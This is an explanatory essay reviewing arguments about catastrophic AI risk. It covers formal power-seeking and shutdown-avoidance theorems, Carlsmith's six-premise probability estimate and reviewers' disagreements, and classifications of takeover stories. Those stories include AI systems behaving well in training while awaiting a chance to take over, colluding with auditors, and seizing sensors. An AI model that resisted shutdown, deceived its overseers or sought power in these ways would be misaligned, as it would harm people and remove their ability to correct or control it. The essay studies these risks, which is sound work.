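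Exact copies are rare, but the conditions are easier to meet for a very patient agent. Shutdown leaves the agent only one way to spend the future, and staying on usually leaves many, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, if a ghost is waiting on the left, going right is optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's real score. The agent has to be patient because a robot that cared only about its next state would have no reason to prefer the hall to being off, since each would be a single state with its own reward.

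The most powerful position is not always the best place to go, so the result isn't true by definition. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads towards three end states, and another leads more directly to two of them. The first action gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal only a third of the time, when the extra end state is the best.

### What the theorem leaves out

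The robot in the example has a goal from the beginning and acts on it perfectly, whereas Christiano's systems acquire their goals in training, and nobody knows beforehand what those goals will be. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that the shuffled versions of a reward function need not be equally likely because designers usually try to specify a good one.

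Assuming optimal behaviour also makes the measure overstate power. Anyone who enters a lottery counts as having the power to win it, because some policy picks the winning ticket. An appendix suggests using the best policy the agent knows about instead, which can change which of two positions is more powerful. For example, one branch might have two endings that are easy to find, and another might have three, two of which the agent can reach only by guessing a single action out of an enormous number. An optimal agent has more power in the second branch, but a real learner has more in the first.

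The model also contains only one agent. Christiano's influence-seekers gain influence at people's expense, whereas the robot takes nothing from anyone when it enters the hall. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why this happens.

One agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would accept any toppings anyone suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses anything. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. That is plausibly the situation in Part II, but it would have to be added to the model as an assumption.

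### From optimal agents to trained ones

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the assumption that agents behave optimally. They consider any procedure that turns a setting into a decision, and call it retargetable if permuting the setting can switch the decision from one set of outcomes to another. For example, suppose Pac-Man's controller reads a number from one to six, and he dies only if the number is one. He lives under five of the six settings, even though the controller doesn't maximize anything. A controller that kills him for every number is not retargetable.

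They prove that if every setting that leads to the first set of outcomes has n distinct permuted versions that lead to the second, then at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first. For the robot, n is 3, which gives the figure of three quarters. The 2021 theorem guaranteed only that at least half of the shuffled reward functions would not favour the smaller set.

A training method can be retargetable too, with the reward function as its setting. Turner and Tadepalli's example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure and avoids traps. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever the reward function. A better algorithm might discover a sword a few rooms away. If it still stays in the first room with a key, the reward for keys must be higher than the reward for swords,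 and swapping the two makes it go to the sword instead. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, so more advanced training would produce stronger tendencies to seek power.

However, developers want training methods to be retargetable. If a method responds to its settings, developers can choose the setting they want, and the number of other settings matters only if they choose the wrong one by mistake. Someone who wants the robot to switch itself off can pick one of the six rankings that make it do so. The theorem suggests that choosing carelessly is dangerous, but it doesn't show how often developers make such mistakes. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results do not prove that people will build unaligned power-seeking systems.

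Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address this problem. They divide the states of the world into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. A goal is training-compatible if the agent's behaviour in the visited states is optimal for it. The rewards for unvisited states don't affect this, so they could be anything.

The agent then enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, but can't return to any state it saw in training. The swapping argument now applies only to the unvisited states. If the agent is patient enough and can reach n states by carrying on that it could keep revisiting, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. With three such states the share is again three quarters, and with 99 it is 99%.

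This result is closer to Part II than the earlier theorems because it starts from Christiano's observation that good performance in training does not distinguish the intended goal from many others. But Krakovna and Kramar have to assume that the agent learns a goal at all, and that training picks this goal uniformly at random from those compatible with good training performance, to get a probability. They list both among the simplifying assumptions they would like future work to examine.

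Their own example casts doubt on the assumption that an agent's goal is drawn at random from those compatible with its training. Researchers trained an agent to play the game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It had learned the wrong goal (a case of goal misgeneralization), but one closely related to what it had done in training. A randomly drawn goal would have given arbitrary values to places in the new levels.

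### What random goals would imply

Suppose training did pick goals at random. In *Instrumental divergence*, Gallow (2024) asks what would follow for Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. Gallow first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help many people get what they want, but most don't try to become one because it would take time and they might fail. Similarly, if all Sia wants is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources would only delay the delivery.

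Gallow then proves that in any one-off decision, random desires are just as likely to favour one act over another as the reverse. The robot example is consistent with this. If the hall had only one door, entering the hall and switching off would be equally likely to be best, so the three quarters comes entirely from the choice the robot still has in the hall. Gallow does find biases towards acts that allow more choices later, towards leaving less to chance, and towards Sia's keeping its present desires. However, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

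But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. In a particular decision, pursuing one of these can give an agent more choices, but it can also leave more to chance. For example, an agent that has improved its own mind may not know what it will choose afterwards.

Tarsney defends more of the original claim, using agents that move through decision trees and can rank the final outcomes in any order. An agent with random goals is more likely to take one branch over another if it offers all the same prospects and some extra ones. If a branch expands the agent's prospects in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent will almost certainly take it, and would accept some risk to get it.

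Most real choices involve tradeoffs, so there may be no answer to which branch gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first branch lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. The table shows the agent's chance of ending up satisfied.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
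|---|---|---|
| Happy with all outcomes but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Happy with only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent takes the first branch if it is easy to satisfy and the second if it is hard to satisfy. To predict the choice, we would need to know whether training tends to produce the first kind of agent or the second.

Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because having such power would serve almost any goal. It may be relatively uninformative about agents with many powerful rivals, for whom pursuing power is risky. Part II starts in the second situation, with many AI systems spread across the economy, and moves towards the first only when a general breakdown leaves people unable to recover. Tarsney's analysis therefore applies better to the end of the story than to the long period before it.

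### How training picks a goal

Alex Turner, first author on the two earlier papers, has since warned against using them this way. In the LessWrong memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) claims to be "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", having written two papers that make them. Turner regrets spending thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems and blames the mistaken idea that reinforcement learning creates systems that try to maximize reward. In modern methods, reward mainly controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network.

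The memo compares counting goals with counting the ways a network could learn to add. There are 100 million pairs of four-digit numbers (counting from 0000), and in one experiment a network trained on 992 of them. It learned to add numbers it had never seen, even though almost every function that gets those 992 sums right gets nearly all the others wrong. If training picked at random among the functions that fit, the network would have memorized its examples and failed on everything else.

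This is a good objection to inferring "probably" from "most", but it doesn't show that training favours safe goals, because a method that favours simple patterns could also favour a simple wrong goal, as in CoinRun. Turner was also arguing against the claim that language models will start scheming even if nobody trains them to pursue goals, which is narrower than Part II's claim. The memo excludes systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents, and Turner still worries about people turning AI into agents and giving those agents large projects.

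Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the counting itself. Suppose that instead of switching off, the robot can enter Dreamland, a network of states where it only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the hall still has three rooms, entering Dreamland is optimal under three quarters of the possible rankings of the twelve endings. Developers could then make most agents harmless by offering them a big enough Dreamland. If that seems absurd because any sensible agent would see that the nine dreams are much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to the agent's behaviour.

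Thorstad makes the same point about people. It isn't just luck that someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, rather than the reverse. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible acts greatly increases the number of shuffled versions of these values that favour crime, but does little to make this person more likely to be a criminal. Values are learned, and the 2021 model includes neither learning nor a training environment.

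Thorstad also argues that the theorems' conclusion is too weak. An agent that avoids shutdown would cause a catastrophe only if it wanted power so much that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Most people find money useful but still wouldn't rob a bank, because they care about other things too.

Thorstad thinks a capable system would probably learn to care about other things too. To illustrate, Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence against Part II, because an influence-seeking system that understood its situation would give the same answer.

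That possibility belongs to the second half of Christiano's argument, most of which has not yet been formalized. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that rewarding such a system for behaving well in training would reinforce the misaligned goals behind its good behaviour. None of the theorems includes an agent that behaves well in training for strategic reasons.

The first half now has a precise but limited form. If an agent is patient and good at pursuing its goals, and being switched off would close off many more outcomes than it leaves open, then staying on is the better choice under most ways of shuffling those goals. This supports Christiano's premise that a wide variety of goals could lead to influence-seeking, at least where influence means keeping options open. It does not show that agents would take influence from people.

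In the second half, the only step Krakovna and Kramar have made precise is that many different goals can fit the same behaviour in training. The goal a system ends up with depends on what the training method favours, and their random draw is only a stand-in for this. If training usually finds goals close to the ones developers rewarded, nearly all trained systems could accept being switched off even though most compatible goals favour resisting. If it tends to produce simple goals that extend far beyond the training tasks, power-seeking could be common even if such goals are a tiny fraction of the compatible ones. A result about "most reward functions" would be true in both cases, so on its own it is almost no evidence about the goals that training produces.

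## An argument with a probability on each premise

People who have to decide how worried to be can estimate the probability of catastrophe by splitting the story into steps and guessing how likely each step is. The power-seeking theorems don't give this probability.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) turns the worry into six premises and assigns a probability to each. Joseph Carlsmith wrote it as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He cites Christiano's story as one source of the worry, and his argument is closest to Part II of that story. For example, he considers misaligned systems that behave well long after deployment and stop only when other systems have disrupted civilization enough to make cooperation less worthwhile. This is much like Christiano's correlated automation failure.

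He leaves out AI systems that do harm without seeking power, because he thinks people could stop them much more easily. This fits Christiano's view that misaligned power-seeking is the main cause of lock-in.

### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
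- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world.

He calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans, but it models only the game, so it has no strategic awareness. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't count as planning unless it chooses its words to achieve some objective. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if people tried to switch it off, and would use that prediction in its plans.

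Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
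| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Premise 2 can be true even if nobody wants strategic awareness for its own sake. Carlsmith's analogy is that if people want tables, and the only ones anyone can make are flammable, then there is an incentive to make flammable tables.

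Under premise 3, a system only has to avoid unintended power-seeking in the situations it actually meets, which is less demanding than perfect alignment. This is partly why Carlsmith put the premise below 50%, although he expected full alignment to be very difficult. He was also unsure how often a dangerous system would look good enough to deploy. It might deceive its developers, or be so useful that some company would knowingly take the risk.

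The damage in premise 4 equals that of about six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come first, so the premise is true only if people fail to respond to them adequately.

He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and choosing optimistic or pessimistic probabilities for every premise gave results from 1% to 40%. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises.

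In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. A change to premise 1 alone could not explain this, because even certainty there would raise the product only to 7.9%. A change to a single premise could push the product past 10% only if it were premise 3 or premise 5, and that premise's probability would have to rise to nearly 80%.

### Where reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the draft and give their own probabilities. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects twelve of these reviews. The overall estimates range from 0.00002% (David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records.

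Soares gave his figures in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The most useful sceptical reviews to compare with his are by Aschenbrenner (2021) and Ben Garfinkel, who both answered the *Alignment report reviewer questions*. The bottom row shows the product of each person's six figures.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Aschenbrenner | Garfinkel | Superforecasters |
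|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 85% | 25% | 30% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 90% | 40% | 15% | 58% |
| 4. Damage over $1 trillion | 65% | 95% | 65% | 50% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 20% | 30% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 50% | 75% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 69% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

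The product of Soares's probabilities is about 170 times Garfinkel's. Premise 3 accounts for a factor of six in that gap, premise 5 for a factor of about three, and premise 1 for slightly less than three. Garfinkel also named premise 3 as his most important disagreement with Carlsmith.

The superforecasters, by contrast, disagreed with Carlsmith mostly about the second half of Clarke's claim 5, whether people lose the ability to put things right. Their probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, so they thought it more likely that people would face a serious alignment problem. But their last three multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%, because they expected people to contain the damage and were less sure than he was that losing power would be a catastrophe.

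The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their figures for the individual premises. The two can differ because each figure is a median across the group, and the product of medians need not equal the median overall estimate. The same group gave APS systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070 but gave artificial general intelligence only a 40% chance of existing by then. The wording of a premise can evidently affect an estimate as much as a forecaster's view of the technology does.

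### Whether six steps bias the answer

Soares thought Carlsmith's method would produce a low number almost regardless of the facts. A person who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will tend to give each step a probability near 50%. Six steps at 50% give a total of about 1.5%, and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this error the multiple stage fallacy, and the usual example is the forecaster Nate Silver's step-by-step estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination.

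The error arises mainly because people don't raise the probability of later steps enough after assuming that earlier ones happened. Suppose a catastrophe takes six steps, and each has a 90% chance if governments and companies are incompetent and a 10% chance if they are competent. If the two cases are equally likely, each step on its own has a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 1.6%. But if the first step happens, governments and companies are probably incompetent, so the chance of the second step rises to 82%. The correct probability of all six steps is about 27%.

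Each of Carlsmith's probabilities is supposed to be conditional on the earlier premises being true, and he warned that it is hard to imagine this properly. He also tried a version with three premises, which again came to about 5%. That isn't much of a test, since he chose the new figures to agree with the old ones.

Soares also complained that Carlsmith had made catastrophe depend on many things going wrong, so that one thing going right was enough for survival. One could reverse this and suppose that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and AI researchers take it seriously and handle it competently. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at only 22.5%.

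Carlsmith replied that some arguments do have many necessary steps, and that the probabilities of those steps should be multiplied. An example is the prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Doing this well means identifying the steps an outcome requires and making any hidden common cause a separate premise. He thought nearly every story of power-seeking catastrophe required most of his premises. In Soares's reversed version, by contrast, people might survive without all three conditions, for example if a mediocre research community solved an easy problem.

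He accepted that his list leaves out some routes. For example, somebody might deploy a dangerous system by accident or build one out of curiosity. He doubted that such routes made up more than half of the risk, but other reviewers may have given them more weight. Daniel Kokotajlo's six probabilities, for example, multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%.

The choice of steps is also partly arbitrary. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much of the same argument in different steps, including a separate claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or deployment.

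I think Soares is right about the direction of the bias, but the bias explains little of his disagreement with Carlsmith. Soares got 77% when he estimated three premises and 69% when he estimated six, so the extra steps lowered his estimate by eight points. Carlsmith's figures for the same three premises multiply to less than 5%. The two disagree about alignment and about how well people would respond to warnings, and they would still disagree however they divided the argument.

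### Objections from the sceptical side

Garfinkel doubted that power-seeking is a natural way for AI to fail. Someone could easily make exploding trousers by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making trousers would produce them by accident. Planes, however, crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it. He thought it was an open question whether an AI system that kills everyone is more like the crashing plane or the exploding trousers.

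He suspected that talk of "objectives" pushes readers towards the plane. A couch potato makes plans (he considers going to the gym, then stays in) and understands the world well enough to count as strategically aware. Yet nobody thinks a slight change to his objectives would make him try to seize power. Carlsmith answered that developers want a system that outperforms people at science, hacking and strategy, and that such abilities could make ordinary objectives dangerous. But he admitted that excellent scientists can be quite like couch potatoes too.

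Garfinkel also asked how training could turn a helpful assistant into a competent conqueror, since trainers would have to keep rewarding many clumsy attempts at conquest along the way. Carlsmith was more worried that trainers would reward good behaviour by a system that was only waiting for a chance to take over. He called this "a pretty specific kind of story" and said he would feel a lot better if he knew it would never happen. This is the step in Part II that the power-seeking theorems leave out, so the largest difference between Soares and Garfinkel depends on something nobody has formalized.

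Aschenbrenner's main objection was to premise 5. He pointed out that China is already a powerful agent that many people consider badly misaligned, with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, and that competition keeps it in check. He expected competition to restrain misaligned AI too, unless one system improved very suddenly or many systems deceived people in the same way for years.

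Carlsmith replied that humans also keep each other in check, but this has not protected chimpanzees from humans. He imagined a world of powerful AI systems that each maximize clicks on a different website. None of them can defeat the others, but people can no longer compete with any of them. Competition protects people only if they have AI on their side that is about as capable as the misaligned systems, and whether they do depends on how hard alignment is. Aschenbrenner's 20% for premise 5 therefore relies partly on optimism about alignment, the problem in premise 3.

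The final probability also depends on what counts as permanent disempowerment. Garfinkel could picture humans being killed or imprisoned, but he was unsure what else would count. He asked about a world like the one in Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, in which digital copies of human minds come to dominate the economy. Carlsmith said it would be "kind of an edge case" if AI systems gained power through trades that everyone agreed to but most people would have rejected on reflection. That case is close to the slow decline in Part I. Two readers who expect the same future could give premise 5 very different probabilities if only one of them counts it as disempowerment.

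### What has changed since 2021

Developments since 2021 have resolved most of the uncertainty in the first two premises. Carlsmith's clearest examples of agentic planners that year were programs that play board games and video games, and he was unsure whether a language model such as GPT-3 planned at all. AI companies now sell language models as agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and spend enormous sums making them more capable. Aschenbrenner's 25% and Garfinkel's 30% for premise 1 now look much too low.

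A strict reader could still doubt that both premises are true. Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability requires a system to automate a task almost completely, and premise 2 would fail if another kind of AI proved more competitive, perhaps one that doesn't use its knowledge of power in making plans. If we nevertheless treat both premises as true and keep everyone's other figures, we get the following results.

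| | Original product | With premises 1 and 2 true |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| Soares | 69% | 81% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The sceptics' estimates rise several times over, but they are still far below Soares's. Settling the question of timelines has not settled the argument.

But the other figures should probably change too. If APS systems arrive in the 2020s, the remaining premises have more than 40 years to come true before 2070, and people have had less time to prepare. Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if artificial general intelligence came after 2070. Aschenbrenner was optimistic partly because he expected other capable AI to come well before dangerous systems, so people could use it to make those systems safe.

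In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude, which is work on the problem in premise 3. He still put the chance that AI destroys or disempowers humanity in double digits. He also wrote that his 2021 report was "somewhat guilty" of ignoring the tradeoffs an AI system would face in deciding whether to seek power if it was not yet powerful enough to be sure of succeeding. Tarsney's analysis suggests that this omission matters, because seeking power is risky for an agent with strong rivals.

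### Drawing the debate as a graph

A list of necessary premises leaves out factors, such as war, that make catastrophe more likely but are not required for it. When Wei Dai suggested further scenarios in response to Christiano's story, Christiano replied that some of them were risk factors that would compound the problems he described. He wanted readers to be able to doubt that war or a sudden jump in AI progress would happen without concluding that there was no risk.

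The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) tried to represent these connections. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a map of the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk, based on a literature review and conversations with experts. The map extends an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. Each node is a hypothesis or an uncertain quantity, and the links show which nodes affect each other node. The project's software also accepts probabilities as inputs.

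In the example of the incompetent world, competence becomes a node with an arrow to each of the six steps. Each step has a probability of 90% if the world is incompetent and 10% if it is competent. A computer can combine these to get the correct answer of 27%, without anyone having to remember to update their estimates partway through.

*Modeling failure modes of high-level machine intelligence*, a post in the project's series, treats the ways AI could go wrong as the model's main outputs, so users can see how hypotheses earlier in the graph affect each kind of failure. One of the earlier topics is mesa-optimization, in which training produces a system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, possibly not the one its developers rewarded. The influence-seekers in Part II arise this way, whereas people choose the proxies in Part I. But both parts involve competition between companies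 and the difficulty of taking back control, so the two stories can share those nodes on a graph. Someone who changed their mind about competition would then have to revise their view of both stories.

The project produced a map of disagreements more than an estimate. When the project was introduced in 2021, the team was still working on the map and had barely begun to collect probabilities from experts and turn the map into a quantitative model.

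This second stage is demanding because a yes-or-no node with five others feeding into it needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of answers. Carlsmith needed only six numbers for his whole argument because he followed a single path, the one on which every answer is yes. A complete account of six yes-or-no questions could need 63, many of them about things nobody has thought through, such as how much damage APS systems would do if there were little incentive to build them.

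## Two ways of sorting catastrophe scenarios

Carlsmith meant his six premises to cover power-seeking AI in general, whether one system takes over or many, and whether AI improves suddenly or gradually. Such an argument can give a probability of catastrophe without distinguishing one story from another. By 2021 there were many stories, and it was hard to tell which were competing accounts and which described much the same events. Researchers have since sorted them by how events unfold and by who is responsible.

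### Sorting by how events unfold

In September 2021 Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven stories in a pair of posts, which Martin introduced in *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios*. They define an AI takeover as a scenario in which AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. The definition doesn't require violence, so both parts of Christiano's post qualify.

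Two of the other stories appeared a week apart that spring. On 31 March, Andrew Critch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021), which describes a "production web". Software companies sell a tool that automates management, and firms that don't use it fall behind. Automated firms in construction, materials, utilities and manufacturing trade increasingly with each other, until as a group they need nothing from outside. Goods are cheap, and workers leave with generous payments. Regulators can't follow the firms' transactions, and courts see no harm to consumers. By the time people are sure that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, the facilities are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The firms gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

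Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, posted on 7 April, describes a world where AI runs factories, investments and armies that people no longer understand, so they judge the AI by its results. Early on, a financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. People respond by penalizing frauds discovered later, adding sensors and auditing the auditors. These fixes work for a long time, but eventually machines build and maintain the sensors too. Finally, the systems seize the sensors and data centres, feed themselves good news forever, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

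Clarke and Martin distinguished the seven stories mainly by whether AI abilities jump much faster than past progress would suggest, whether one system takes over or many do, and what type of alignment failure occurs. In an outer failure, developers train a system on a bad objective and it pursues that objective, like a police AI that learns to reduce reported crime. In an inner failure, training produces a system with some other goal, such as not being switched off.

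| Story | Speed | Systems | Alignment failure | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box (the classic single superintelligence) | Fast | One | Outer or inner | The system rapidly improves itself |
| Flash economy (Critch's production web in about two years) | Fast | Many | Outer | The machines' factories become too well defended |
| Christiano's Part I | Slow | Many | Outer | No single moment |
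| Christiano's later story | Slow | Many | Outer | Systems can seize the sensors undetected |
| Production web | Slow | Many | Outer | People can't stop firms from using up vital resources |
| Christiano's Part II | Slow | Many | Inner | A war, disaster or cyberattack |
| Soft takeoff (Daniel Kokotajlo's story of one AI pulling ahead) | Slow | One | Outer or inner | One system can defeat all its rivals |

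The three variables allow eight combinations, and the stories cover seven of them. The missing one involves many systems that improve suddenly and have inner failures. Three of the stories share a single combination.

Two of those three, the production web and Christiano's later story, describe slow takeovers by many capable, goal-directed systems under strong competitive pressure, a similarity Christiano noted. Critch blames competition between firms, while Christiano blames what each machine is trying to do. Rohin Shah, who summarized both for his newsletter, thought each story needed both a failure of coordination and a failure of intent alignment, and would no longer be very plausible if people fixed either one.

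Clarke and Martin separated the three stories by their degree of outer misalignment. They pictured training as rewarding a system when the world looks good through a window made of human feedback and measurements. They thought the window was widest in Part I, narrower in Christiano's later story and narrowest in the production web, where firms don't seek human approval at all. A narrower window makes the point of no return come earlier and extinction more likely. They gave roughly even odds that some people would survive Part I, mostly without power, but saw extinction as the only likely outcome of the production web.

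This ranking is hard to reconcile with the stories. The objectives in Part I are single figures such as reported crimes, but in Christiano's later story people watch the same events through satellites and a hundred spare cameras. He also wrote that society handles AI more competently in that story than he expects it to. Clarke and Martin had warned that they were interpreting other people's scenarios and could be wrong.

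### A blank in the production web

Clarke and Martin classed the production web as an outer failure because its firms maximize production. However, Critch wrote that this describes the firms' objectives only loosely, and that the true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters". If so, nobody in the story knows whether the firms are pursuing what their training rewarded or something else, and calling it an outer failure assumes the former when Critch left the question open.

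Christiano raised this gap in the comments, asking why any firm would maximize production if its AI served its shareholders. He argued that an aligned firm could be just as automated and efficient and still spend its profits on what its owners wanted, presumably including their own survival. Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees, so each firm could be fairly well aligned with the people who deal with it while the web of firms as a whole was misaligned with humanity.

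Critch also expected firms that seek only more resources to outcompete those that spend resources on human ends. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. He estimated that if one investor saved 95% of their income while everyone else saved 99%, the economy could grow 10,000-fold before that investor's share fell by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the share falls by only about 31%, which strengthens his argument. Competition alone might therefore leave people with enough to live on, unless the machines also refuse to hand over what they earn.

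The two also disagreed about what an outer failure is. Critch asked whether Christiano's title referred to each machine or to the whole ecosystem of machines. Christiano said every machine in the story was misaligned. The financial adviser, for example, knows its client will be unhappy when they discover the Ponzi scheme, but invests anyway.

But Christiano had no precise definition of outer or inner alignment, and considered both even less well defined than intent alignment. He said the terms belong to a particular method, in which developers first find a training objective that reflects what people want and then produce a system that pursues it. Most possible systems don't come from a method with two such separate steps. He put "(outer)" in the title only to flag an assumption that the machines keep pursuing a natural extension of what their training rewarded. He thought this assumption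 was one of the least realistic parts of the story.

Changing that assumption makes little difference. In one of Christiano's variations, the systems have some unrelated goal and behave well in training to gain power. Failure then usually comes earlier, but he expected the story to be broadly similar. Clarke and Martin also doubted that the distinction had any practical effect in the brain-in-a-box scenario. So the variable that separates Part I from Part II is hard to define and, in some stories, has little effect on what happens.

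### Why people would keep going

In a fast story, people have little time to react once the dangerous system exists. Anyone telling a slow story has to explain why people keep deploying dangerous systems for years. In their second post, Clarke and Martin therefore compared the stories on four further points: the decisions people must get wrong, the competitive pressure they face, the abilities AI needs to take over, and how far short-term fixes can correct misbehaviour.

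They called the last of these "hackability" and argued that a middling level is the most dangerous. If repairs always work, there is no catastrophe, and if they never work, a series of accidents will probably frighten people into slowing down. But if repairs work only until systems become much more capable, people will gain confidence and hand over more control in the meantime. Christiano's later story follows this pattern, and so does Part I, where people fix their proxies for a while.

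The strength of the competitive pressure is harder to judge, and the precedents conflict. States sometimes refrained from using nuclear weapons in wars where they might have gained from it, but industry kept burning fossil fuels after the first plausible evidence of climate change. Clarke and Martin thought the comparison with climate change would be closer if profits came long before any visible damage and the damage fell on everyone instead of on the firm responsible.

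The four points also helped them invent stories. In one, countries automate their armies with systems that pursue their operators' goals fairly well but misjudge one another's strength. The systems commit themselves to wars over resources and can't be told to stand down. In another, early accidents badly weaken society before anyone can learn from them. The best argument for the scheme may be that varying one assumption at a time can reveal dangers nobody had written about.

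### What researchers considered likely

A classification doesn't show which stories are probable. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, most of them at organisations such as Open Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute. Seventy-five replied, a response rate of 56%. They had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among five scenarios and "other":

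- **Superintelligence:** a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- **Part II:** training accidentally produces many influence-seeking systems, which fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- **Part I:** AI pursues easily measured goals and people permanently lose some influence over the future, without either of the first two scenarios also happening.
- **War:** people fight a catastrophic war that would not have happened without developments in AI.
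- **Misuse:** somebody intentionally uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war.

The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Respondents disagreed a lot despite these similar medians. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the options. On average, answers differed from the mean by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. If the respondents had split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different option, the average difference would have been about 28 points. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

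Part I had the highest mean of the three takeover scenarios, at 18% against 16% each for Part II and superintelligence, but respondents typically disagreed with each other by much more than this. The comparison is also awkward because Christiano expected a robot takeover to follow soon after Part I, so two respondents who imagined the same future could have classified it differently.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett advised caution for similar reasons. They doubted that their scenarios were mutually exclusive and said they would do many things differently next time. They also defined an AI catastrophe as one that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A nuclear war in 2050 would count if a well-aligned AI could have prevented it, and one respondent remembered being unsure whether to include such cases.

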